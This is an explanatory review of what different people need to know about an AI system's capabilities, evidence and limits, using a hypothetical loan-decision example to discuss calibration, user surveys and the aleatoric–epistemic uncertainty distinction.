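# What people need to know about an AI system's abilities, evidence and limits, and how to communicate its uncertainty

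## What people need to know about an AI system, and why

The legibility of an AI system is how far the people concerned can find, understand and act on information about it. They include anyone who uses the system's output, checks it from outside or is affected by it, and they rarely want the same information. An engineer supervising a coding agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a terminal) wants to know which files it has changed. A patient whose scan an AI system has analysed may only want to know whether a doctor has looked at it too. Researchers have studied parts of the subject as transparency, explainability and interpretability, overlapping terms whose definitions vary between fields. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) avoids some of this confusion by listing the roles people can have in relation to a system and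 working out what each role needs.

### A lender and three people

A hypothetical lender uses an AI to read each loan application, estimate the chance that the applicant will repay, and draft a decision. For one applicant, the AI estimates a 71% chance and drafts a refusal, because the lender requires at least 80%. But the applicant started a better-paid job two months ago, and the AI based its estimate on a record that still shows the old salary.

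The lender is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. A loan officer reads the draft and can send, change or overrule it. The officer is an operator, someone who uses or supervises a system's output and can act on it. An outside auditor, who had no part in building the system, checks the lender's claims about it. The applicant is an affected person because the output has consequences for them, even though they never use the software.

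Tomsett and colleagues also use a loan scenario, but divide the roles more finely. They separate the staff who deal with applicants from the senior staff who set the lending rules, and they give a role to past borrowers whose data trained the model. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) allows one bank employee to hold both staff roles, as the loan officer does here. Separating the roles matters when the person using the AI has no real power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, asks organisations to write down each person's competencies, discretion and responsibilities. In its worked example, a hiring manager has been trained to read the AI's score and is free to ignore it. A loan officer without that freedom would gain little from learning that a draft was wrong.

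### Four kinds of information

Capability is what the system can do and how well it does it. For example, its estimates are reliable for salaried applicants but poor for the self-employed. Current state is what the system is doing or has just done, such as whether it has sent the refusal or only drafted it. The evidence basis is the sources, data and reasoning behind an output, which here include a salary figure that is two months out of date. Recovery options are the ways to correct or reverse an error, such as undoing an action, calling in a human or appealing a decision.

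| Person | What they must decide | Information that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer (operator) | Send the draft, change it, or pass the case to someone senior | Capability: how often estimates go wrong for applicants like this one. Evidence basis: which records went in. Current state: whether the letter has gone |
| Auditor | Whether the lender's claims about the system are true | Capability: test results the auditor can rerun. Current state: a log of past outputs and model versions. Evidence basis: the data behind each decision. Recovery options: whether appeals work |
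| Applicant (affected person) | Accept the refusal, correct the record, appeal, or go elsewhere | Evidence basis: the data about them. Recovery options: who will look again, and by when |

The auditor's needs are the most demanding. Tomsett and colleagues say that someone investigating a past decision needs the system to have stored the decision and its explanation, or to regenerate exactly the explanation the operator saw at the time. If the auditor asks what would have happened with a higher salary, the system has to respond as it would have on the day of the decision, which takes a lot of resources when the model keeps learning. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) frame the auditor's question as whether an outsider can reconstruct what the system did without privileged access to the vendor. They also insist that a capability claim counts only if it has a test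 condition, a criterion for success and a stated point at which it fails. Both work for the organisation that develops the system they evaluate. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which sets out criteria for outside reviewers, also covers recovery. Under its criteria, a system scores lower if the people it affects have no route to recourse.

These interests can clash. An applicant wants to know what would change the answer, but a lender may worry, as Tomsett and colleagues note, that applicants who understand the system too well will game it. That is a reason to be careful about publishing the exact weight the model gives to each fact, but a poor reason to hide an applicant's own salary figure, since disclosing it reveals very little about the model and lets the applicant fix the mistake.

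### Published, understood, acted on

Suppose the lender puts a long technical document on its website, with a 95% accuracy figure on page 30. It has published information about the system's capability, but the applicant may not understand that information or be able to do anything with it.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes between supplying an explanation and supplying one that people can understand. It treats accuracy as a further test, because an explanation that everybody understands can still be false. A refusal letter that blames "insufficient income" is clear, but it is accurate only if income really drove the estimate. The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes a similar demand under the name "intelligent openness". The talk *Trustworthy Algorithms* summarises this as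 requiring information to be accessible, intelligible, useable and assessable, not just disclosed. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) adds that disclosure supports accountability only where some audience can engage with it critically. End-users in its survey were less satisfied with current practice than the people who build AI.

People need information about an AI system that they can act on. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) showed nine doctors and five teachers mock-ups of AI tools, one for drug doses and one for placing students in courses, and asked what they would do with each piece of information. The answers yielded 12 kinds of information and 60 actions. One teacher, looking at a 95% accuracy figure, was unsure what accuracy meant and asked, "But what happens to the other 5% that are not correct?" The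 figure was not much use without a way to correct errors, and the teacher wondered how many of those students would know how to do so.

Participants also wanted to know how quickly help would come. One doctor would wait at most 20 minutes for an answer to a medical question, and one teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to fix an error. But participants mostly described using information to think. Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 mental actions, such as setting expectations or comparing options, and 470 that involved using the system or doing something outside it. These counts come from fourteen people talking through a screen that did not respond to clicks, so they don't show how often people would do these things at work. They do suggest that information can be useful even when no visible action follows, as when an applicant reads the reasons for a decision and chooses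 not to appeal.

### How sure, and how often right

The 71% in the refused application could be wrong for several reasons. The output may vary from run to run. Ozturk and Aydiner cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at a setting meant to remove randomness, gave 80 different outputs. The model may have learned too little about applicants like this one. The data may be inaccurate, out of date or too limited to settle the question. Conditions may also have changed since training, so that a model trained on data from years of cheap credit is now assessing borrowers whose repayments have jumped.

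A system's stated confidence, the certainty it expresses in words or numbers, has to summarise all of this. People can check it against results in two ways, and it can pass one check and fail the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the lender makes loans to ten borrowers its AI predicted would repay, and eight do. Here are three ways the AI could have spread its confidence across those ten predictions.

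| System | Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all ten | Exact | None (0.5) |
| B | 99% for the eight who repaid, 90% for the two who did not | Poor: far too confident | Perfect (1.0) |
| C | 100% for five, who all repaid; 60% for the other five, of whom three repaid | Exact | Partial (0.81) |

The discrimination figures use a standard measure, the area under the curve (AUC). If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Eight right answers and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. In system C, the right answer has the higher confidence in ten pairs and ties in six, so the AUC is 13 out of 16.

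Which property matters depends on the job. A loan officer with time to recheck two files would do best with system B, because its two least confident answers are for the two bad loans. System A's confidence doesn't show which files to recheck. Someone setting aside money for bad debts would prefer A, since B's average confidence of 97% implies almost no losses. In practice, ten answers are far too few to measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated system that gives ten independent answers at 80% confidence will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time. The lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

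Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean how well a person's trust matches the system's real performance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies in this field and found that few measured behaviour after the AI had made mistakes. In one that did, people's reported trust fell by more than their actual reliance on the AI. Six studies is a small base, but this finding is a reason to be wary of using trust questionnaires to measure what people do.

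The behaviour itself can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as when the loan officer sends the refusal based on the old salary. Disuse, as Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) call it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, is rejecting output that is good. They also list a case where the operator rightly overrides a wrong output but replaces it with another mistake. A remedy for overreliance can produce disuse. If the AI is right eight times in ten, an officer who accepts everything makes two errors in ten decisions, and one who rejects everything makes eight. Any test of a warning label or a confidence display therefore has to count both kinds of error.

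### Where these ideas came from

Chen and colleagues wrote their report at the US Army Research Laboratory for operators who supervise robots and other automated machines. They started from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. On this they based their situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which has three levels of information for the operator. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its predictions, including the chance of success and the uncertainty around it. An operator short of time may need only levels 1 and 3. None of the levels covers recovery, though Chen and colleagues separately asked for ways to let operators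 change a machine's assumptions. They also said that more transparency should sometimes lower trust, because an operator who can see that a machine is unreliable should rely on it less.

A later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes an early experiment in which people watched for threats in a simulated environment while keeping track of a supply-carrying robot. They predicted the robot's future state better when the display showed all three levels than when it showed only the first two. Marking how uncertain the robot was about its information brought no further benefit on that task, although the review cites other studies in which such information did help.

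Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) extended the subject from robots to everyday software and reduced 168 candidate recommendations to 18. Several closely match the four kinds of information: make clear what the system can do, how well it can do it and why it did what it did, make errors easy to correct, and tell users when capabilities change. The team then asked 49 design practitioners to look for each guideline in 20 popular products. They found 313 cases of products following a guideline and 277 of products breaking one. Products were often good at showing what they could do but much worse at showing how well they did it, or why; one navigation app called a route the "best route" without giving its criteria. The practitioners sometimes confused the guidelines on what, how well and why, and Amershi and colleagues reworded all three. The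 study shows that designers can recognise the guidelines in real products, but it did not measure whether users decide better when a product follows them. The guidelines are also written for users, so they barely cover someone in the applicant's position.

NIST's 2021 report added the principle of "knowledge limits", under which a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds. Someone may submit a picture of an apple, which is outside the program's domain, or a picture of a bird too blurry to identify. For the lender, the apple would be a business loan application sent to a model trained on personal loans, and the blurry bird would be an applicant with almost no credit history. A confidence threshold can catch the second case only if confidence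 discriminates. With system C, a threshold of 90% passes the five sound loans and sends the other five to a human, but with system A, every threshold either passes all ten or stops all ten. A threshold may miss the business loan because a model can attach high confidence to a case unlike anything it was trained on, so the lender would need a separate check on the type of application.

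## Surveys and interviews: what people say they need

Researchers have asked people who use, build and regulate AI systems what they want to know about these systems. They have also asked a few people whom these systems might be used to assess. The answers vary with the person's role and with how the researcher asks. People who choose from a list of features ask for different things than people who have to think of the questions themselves.

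### A survey of 400 people

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers and policy advisers. Respondents rated the importance of 13 transparency features from 1 to 5, then said whether an AI tool they had used offered each one. Six are things a user might see while using the tool, such as source citations, confidence indicators and usage limits (statements of what the system should not be used for). The other seven concern how an organisation builds and runs the system, and include independent audits, privacy policies and ways to challenge an output.

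Smith and colleagues measured the gap between what people want and what they think they have. They converted each average importance rating to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. For privacy information, end-users' importance rating was about 91, and 66% said they had it, a gap of 25 points. Builders' rating was about 87, and 80% said they had it, a gap of 7 points.

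| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average gap over the 13 features | About 35 points | Just under 20 | Just over 20 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 points | 29 | 30 |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

All three groups rated the features at 82 to 84 on average, so they differ mainly in what they believe their tools provide. For example, most end-users had never come across a system card, in which a developer describes a model or system, its tests and its known limits. End-users who had seen one rated the cards 69 out of 100 for usefulness, compared with 80 among builders, so publicising the cards would solve only part of the problem.

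The gap is a rough measure because it subtracts a share of people from an average rating. If everyone rated a feature 4 out of 5 and three-quarters of people had it, the gap would be zero, even though a quarter lacked something they thought important. The gap also leaves out everyone who answered "don't know". That hardly matters for features on the screen, where 10 to 35 people couldn't say, but 121 of the 400 couldn't say whether independent audits of their tool were available. Suppose 40 people in 100 say a tool has audits, 20 say it doesn't and 40 don't know. This method puts availability at 67%, but it would be 40% if people who don't know were counted as lacking the information. The second figure is arguably a better measure of what people can find and use.

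A "no" may also mean that the respondent didn't notice the feature. About a third of the end-users who gave a definite answer said their tool offered no privacy information, but Smith and colleagues note that current tools mostly put it in privacy policies and settings pages. Some respondents probably never looked there, and others may have looked but found nothing they could understand. This doubt applies less to confidence indicators, because builders also reported a large gap and they tend to know where to look. Experiments are needed to show whether such indicators would improve decisions.

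End-users cared more than the other groups about citations and about whether an answer is true. Builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how the system works. Policymakers gave more weight than the other groups to training data, social impact and independent audits. About a third of policymakers also prioritized knowing that AI had produced an output, compared with 13–15% of end-users and builders.

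Priorities also shifted with the task. Respondents read a chatbot's answer about where the magnetic north pole is, then a second example suited to their role, and each time picked the three additions they would find most useful. For end-users, the second example was an answer about the causes of a headache lasting more than four hours, and the share who picked usage limits rose from 12% to 44%. The higher stakes probably explain much of that rise, but the wording changed too. The limits statement restricted the system to study support in the first example, while in the second it was advice to consult a medical professional, which is useful in itself. The confidence statement gave a figure of 96% both times, so the survey did not test whether end-users would want to see a lower figure, such as 55%. Only 8% of end-users picked a way to report the headache answer or ask for a review, but people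 refused a loan might choose differently because they would have a decision to appeal.

Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific, an online panel of paid study participants, and 110 through their own professional networks. Two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States or South Africa. Most of the policymakers were contacts of the team or contacts of those contacts. Even a random sample of 56 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the difference between 49% of policymakers and 53% of builders could easily be due to chance. The figure for end-users is too far below both to be explained by sampling error, but it comes only from people who already use generative AI and answer online surveys.

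### Doctors, analysts and officials

Professionals who might act on an AI system's output ask narrower questions. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted above all to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. One pointed out that a model trained only on patients at stage N1 might not suit a patient at N2. (The N stage describes how far a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes.) The clinicians also asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had excluded. End-users might ask the same about a chatbot's training data, but they have no equivalent of a patient to compare with it.

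Clinicians also wanted performance figures that relate to a decision. The AUC summarizes how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones across all thresholds, but a doctor decides whether to treat at one threshold. The doctor needs to know how many sick patients the model misses and how many healthy ones it flags at that threshold. One clinician said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still get this balance wrong for a given question. Several wanted to know when a result was "good enough" to act on. The AI experts, not the clinicians, asked for uncertainty bands around predictions. The experts also suggested showing pop-up warnings or blocking predictions for patients outside the model's scope. Clinicians were divided on this. Some expected colleagues to ignore another pop-up, and some thought the doctor should judge whether a model applied.

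Other clinical studies found more interest in uncertainty. Physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted error rates and proper validation, which patients did not emphasise, and a radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewees discussing chest X-ray tools asked for confidence levels, a list of the findings the AI is good or bad at, and a way to report its errors. Few clinicians seem to want the technical explanations that much research has focused on. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* covered devices that adjust their stimulation of the nervous system to its activity, and only three of the 20 clinicians interviewed brought up formal explanation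 methods, such as ranking the inputs by their influence.

In intelligence work, one person checks the AI and another makes the decision. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including British intelligence analysts and other government staff, and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. They concluded that analysts should have error rates and details of where the model and its training data came from. The analyst would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine those into one confidence rating. That rating would inform the standard wording that officials already read. A single rating suits busy readers, but it can't show whether a model is often wrong or just inconsistent, so Hughes and colleagues wanted the technical detail to be available on request.

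The officials in the exercise responded to a fictional threat to an election, using the output of an invented AI classifier. Only a minority asked how developers had trained or tested the model. All the officials were uncomfortable relying on an output they could not interpret. They wanted corroboration from other intelligence sources, an expert in the room and some form of official approval for the model. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The exercise took place in January 2024, and Hughes and colleagues expected officials to need less reassurance as they got used to AI, so the strength of these demands may have changed.

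It is less clear how analysts would interpret an AI system's own statement of uncertainty. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) planned to show analysts such statements and interview them about their interpretations, but had not yet done so.

### People whom a decision affects

People affected by an AI system's decisions want to know why the system exists. For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people with little technical knowledge of AI. Half considered an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to score job-seekers' chances of finding work, and the other half considered a wristband that detects falls among older people. Each group included both people the system might affect, such as job-seekers and retirees, and professionals such as job counsellors and care workers. Participants could spend half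 an hour asking an interviewer anything they liked before voting on whether to adopt the system.

Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about the intention behind the system, and most of the 18 questions about intention concerned the employment algorithm. Participants also asked who was responsible for that algorithm and how it would change conversations between counsellors and job-seekers. A counsellor asked about "options for correction", and a job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis and asked whether there was a right of appeal. Questions about the wristband were more practical, such as whether people could shower with it. The clinicians' and officials' main requests don't cover the reason for using the system, probably because both groups take its purpose for granted. Questions about purpose are also hard to answer well, since an organisation can state a purpose that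 outsiders cannot check.

The interviews show how much a list can shape people's answers. Participants came up with their own questions for the first 15 minutes, then had a list for the next 15, based on questions that AI practitioners had collected. Of the 388 questions they asked, 187 were about the system's technical details, and many of those came only after they had seen the list. Participants asked about errors and limitations without prompting, but nobody asked how reliable the predictions were until they saw the question on the list. In Smith and colleagues' survey, where confidence indicators were on the list from the start, people rated them as important. They may really want these indicators, since people can recognise a need they could not have put into words, but a rating on a list is weak evidence that they would look for the feature.

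*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions on the subject, lists what a person needs to challenge a decision. They must first know that the decision exists, then know that there is a way to contest it, and then have enough of an explanation to judge whether contesting it is worthwhile. The submissions contained little detail about what that explanation should include.

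Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, asked 165 online workers about three kinds of explanation for predictions about loans and staff resignations. One described a typical case, another described what differences would have changed the result, and the third recommended specific steps. Participants found the third kind the most actionable. But they were reading about fictional people and never had to carry out the steps. If an applicant's record showed an old salary, for example, the explanation might advise them to find better-paid work when they had already done so.

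The evidence on affected people is thinner than the evidence on professionals. The Austrian agency never deployed its algorithm, so the job-seekers in Schmude and colleagues' study were imagining its effects, and no one in Singh and colleagues' study had been refused anything. Someone who had actually been refused and faced an appeal deadline might ask for less background and more about what to do next.

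### Wanting information and using it well

People can become more confident in a decision about an AI system without feeling that they understand the system better. After their half-hour of questions, nine of Schmude and colleagues' participants were more confident in their decision, but only four said they understood the system better and six said they understood it less. One of the six said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." That person may have learned more than those who only became more confident, but the interviewers did not test anyone's understanding. Others wanted someone else to make the judgement and asked what the interviewer or their family thought. Some said they would probably not care about the system even if an agency used it on them, because they had no interest in it or thought their opinion would make no difference.

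Satisfaction is no better a guide. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) compared how physicians and patients with type 2 diabetes judged health information from AI. Patients judged it against having no information, and physicians against what good care requires, so an answer that satisfies a patient could alarm a doctor who notices what it leaves out. The two groups did not rate the same answers, so the study can't show how often an answer that pleased a patient was unsafe.

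Questions about trust have a similar weakness. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. An explanation that raises trust in a system that is often wrong will increase overreliance.

Mingels and colleagues began their interviews on the premise that more and better information would lead clinicians to use AI safely, but they came to doubt it. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 16 interviews and found that clinicians cared more about what to do with an output than about how the model worked. Some learned by trying things out. One would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the prediction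 changed. This clinician knew that the model used age and had found a way to act on that, but the model had learned from patients' real ages, and the interviews give no evidence that the altered prediction was more accurate.

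## Theory: where uncertainty comes from and what each kind calls for

A loan officer who sees only "71%" can't tell whether to run the system again, ask for a payslip or pass the case to a colleague. The right step depends on whether the uncertainty comes from the output, the model, the data or a change in the world since training.

### Four origins

Output uncertainty arises because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the lender runs one application through the model ten times and gets estimates between 66% and 83%, two of them above the 80% threshold. A useful message would be "two of ten runs would have approved this loan". The officer should then treat the case as borderline and decide it by reading the file. If all ten estimates had fallen between 69% and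 73%, the officer could ignore the variation, since every run would lead to a refusal. The lender can also average many runs, but the average will still contain any mistake that all the runs share.

A model may have too little relevant training data. For example, a lending model might be trained on 50,000 salaried borrowers but only 40 seasonal workers. Running it again won't make its estimate for a seasonal worker more reliable, because every run relies on the same 40 people. A message such as "this estimate is based on 40 similar applicants" gives the loan officer a reason to consult someone who has lent to seasonal workers, and the applicant a reason to ask for that. Over time, the lender can also collect more records of loans to seasonal workers.

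The refusal described earlier resulted from a data error, because the applicant's record still showed an old salary. The message should give that figure with its source and date, so that the applicant can spot the mistake in seconds and send a new payslip. A figure can also be accurate but unrepresentative, such as a month's pay that includes a lot of overtime. A year of payslips would fix that. More training data would fix neither problem, because both are in one person's file.

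The world can also change after a system is trained. Suppose a town's factory closes and the share of local borrowers who repay falls from 90% to 60%. This is a distribution shift, which means the system now handles cases that differ from those it was built or tested on. The officer needs to be told that the training data end before the closure and that estimates for the town may be far too high. The officer can then set the estimate aside and ask about the applicant's current job. The lender should suspend automatic approvals in the town until it has new repayment figures. This also protects borrowers, because the system may now approve loans they cannot repay.

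The lender can detect the first two problems by rerunning the model and counting similar applicants in its training data. To discover an outdated salary or a closed factory, it needs information from outside the system.

### Chance and ignorance

Researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the thing predicted, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and filling them could reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, whose flips no amount of training would let a model predict with better than 50% accuracy. Another survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model trained mostly on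 English that has to work in a language with little training text. For the lender, uncertainty from an unforeseeable illness that leads to a default is aleatoric, and uncertainty from having too few records of seasonal workers is epistemic.

The distinction matters to a lender deciding what data to buy. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, more cases reduce epistemic uncertainty and more facts about each case reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Defaults that look random when the lender has four facts about each borrower might be partly predictable with ten. But extra facts usually increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model has to learn how they relate to default from the same number of borrowers.

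To put numbers on the two kinds, developers often train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their predictions. Such a group is called an ensemble. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. The total uncertainty of an ensemble is the entropy of its average prediction, and it splits exactly into two parts:

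total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + their disagreement.

Researchers commonly interpret the average as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Here is the formula for two models that estimate the chance of repayment.

| The two estimates | Total | Average of the individual models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
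| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

An officer who saw only the average estimate, 50%, could not tell the top row from the middle one. When both models give 50%, repayment looks like a coin toss and more records of the same kind seem unlikely to help. When one gives 90% and the other 10%, at least one of them is badly wrong, so it makes sense to look for more evidence.

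The formula uses only the models' predictions, so it can't detect a change that doesn't affect them. In the bottom row, both models still give 90% after the factory closes, when the true figure is 60%. The total stays at 0.47 bits with no disagreement, although someone who knew the true rate would face 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Out of 100 loans, the lender expects 10 defaults and gets 40. The formula can also miss an outdated salary, because both models use the same wrong figure.

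*JUCAL* describes how common neural networks tend to extend the trends they have learned, which often pushes their estimates towards 0% or 100% for cases far from the training data. If several networks' estimates move the same way, the networks disagree less where they have the least evidence. Their confidence is sometimes justified. If every electronic component above 100°C in the training data failed, one at 500°C will almost certainly fail too. But the networks' agreement alone does not show whether a trend will continue.

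### When more of the same data cannot help

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty never shrinks, however much ordinary training data a developer adds. Suppose the lender is predicting repayment in a town whose factory has just closed. The repayment rate will be either 90% or 10%, with equal probability, depending on whether the workers can find other jobs, and every training record predates the closure. The best estimate is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knew whether the workers could find jobs would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the other 0.53 bits are epistemic. A million more records from before the closure would not reduce those 0.53 bits, but a handful from after it would remove most of them.

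In an ensemble that represented this situation properly, half the models would estimate 90% and half 10%, as in the middle row of the table. But ordinary training rewards each model for the best single estimate, which is 50%, so they all give that estimate, as in the top row. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, trained on a problem with these probabilities, the measured disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to about 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true figure stayed at 0.53. A lender relying on that measurement would attribute the uncertainty to chance and stop looking for evidence.

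Calibration tests would not reveal the mistake, because 50% is the best estimate those records allow. They would detect the models that still give 90% when 60% of borrowers repay, but only after enough repayments had come due.

Disagreement can also be too high. Young shows that, in a simpler type of model with too little data to determine its weights, the spread of predictions depends on how widely the developer scattered the random starting weights. Real ensembles fall between these two extremes, so how much their models disagree depends partly on how the developer trained them.

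Young concludes that a single figure for epistemic uncertainty doesn't distinguish between a need for more data and a need for different data. A few relevant cases in the training data reduce the problem but don't remove it. If one record in 10,000 comes from a town that has lost its main employer, a set of 1,000 records will contain no such case about 90% of the time.

One could object that researchers who call epistemic uncertainty reducible mean only that some data somewhere would reduce it. Young replies that this concedes the point, since the definition then depends on which data one can get. Many systems also respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more samples from the usual source, which assumes that those samples would reduce it. The proofs use constructed examples and don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. But it occurs whenever an outcome depends on something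 that never varied in the training data, which is common for a lender with records from only a few good years.

### Direct and indirect uncertainty

A lender can still warn people about uncertainty that it can't measure. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, about a fact or quantity itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it. "71%, and probably between 62% and 80%" expresses direct uncertainty, while "The salary on file is two months old" expresses indirect uncertainty.

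The entropy formula covers only direct uncertainty, and a model can produce a narrow range from poor evidence, as the two models did after the factory closed. In that situation an honest lender may be able to offer only an indirect statement, because nobody yet has the data to work out a better range.

Indirect statements are also easier for an applicant to act on. An applicant who learns that the salary is out of date can correct it, but can do little about a range of 62% to 80%. However, indirect statements don't show how large the uncertainty is. "We have seen few applicants like you" might mean that the estimate could be off by 2 points or by 30. Where the lender can measure both kinds, it should report both.

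### Is the two-way split worth keeping?

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed, especially for language models. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the standard definitions contradict one another. For example, a model may have narrowed the possibilities to two: an applicant is certain to repay, or certain not to. Its epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it means the number of possibilities left.

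Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict as well. If a developer fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some error remains no matter how much data they add. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because more data can't remove it, while others disagree because a better model could. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that common methods miss this sort of bias, so they overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty. The paper would allow such estimates in high-stakes decisions only where end-users fully understand the limitations. That condition is demanding, since one teacher in Mansi and colleagues' study was unsure what an accuracy figure meant.

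Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of a wide range of methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. If the two nearly always rise and fall together, showing both gives a loan officer little more information than showing one.

Conversation also makes it harder to tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues use the question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. No training would remove this ambiguity for a chatbot that has to answer immediately, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But it also looks epistemic, because a chatbot that can ask "In which country?" can resolve it. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries were similarly ambiguous. For such cases,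 they want systems to ask follow-up questions and then explain which answers remain possible, why, and what would settle the matter.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. They also show that the terms in the entropy formula can be poor estimates of how much uncertainty further data would remove. They propose starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty as the loss a person should expect even after making the best available choice.

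That gives a different answer from entropy. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on a default, so it breaks even when the probability of repayment is 80%. If the estimated probability is 50%, the lender does best to refuse, but it misses out on $1,000 half the time, an expected loss of $500. At 80%, lending and refusing both carry an expected loss of $800. Entropy is highest at 50%, but this lender has most to gain from certainty at 80%, so its officers should look hardest at files near that threshold. An applicant would weigh the losses differently, which would change the measure. Somebody also has to specify the losses, which is much harder for a general chatbot than for a lender.

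Language models are also too large for the standard calculation. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that there is no tractable way to estimate the disagreement term at their scale, and uses a variance-based approximation instead. Anyone who reads an "epistemic uncertainty" score for a language model should therefore ask what the developer measured.

### Finer taxonomies

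Some critics want more categories. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the two-way split "too crude" for language models. They identify four sources of uncertainty in the steps by which a model produces an answer. These are the input, the model's parameters, the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, and decoding, which turns those probabilities into text. This scheme helps a developer decide which component to examine. It is less useful for detecting that the world has changed, because it defines each source by the variation it causes in the output, and a model that gives the same outdated answer every time shows no variation.

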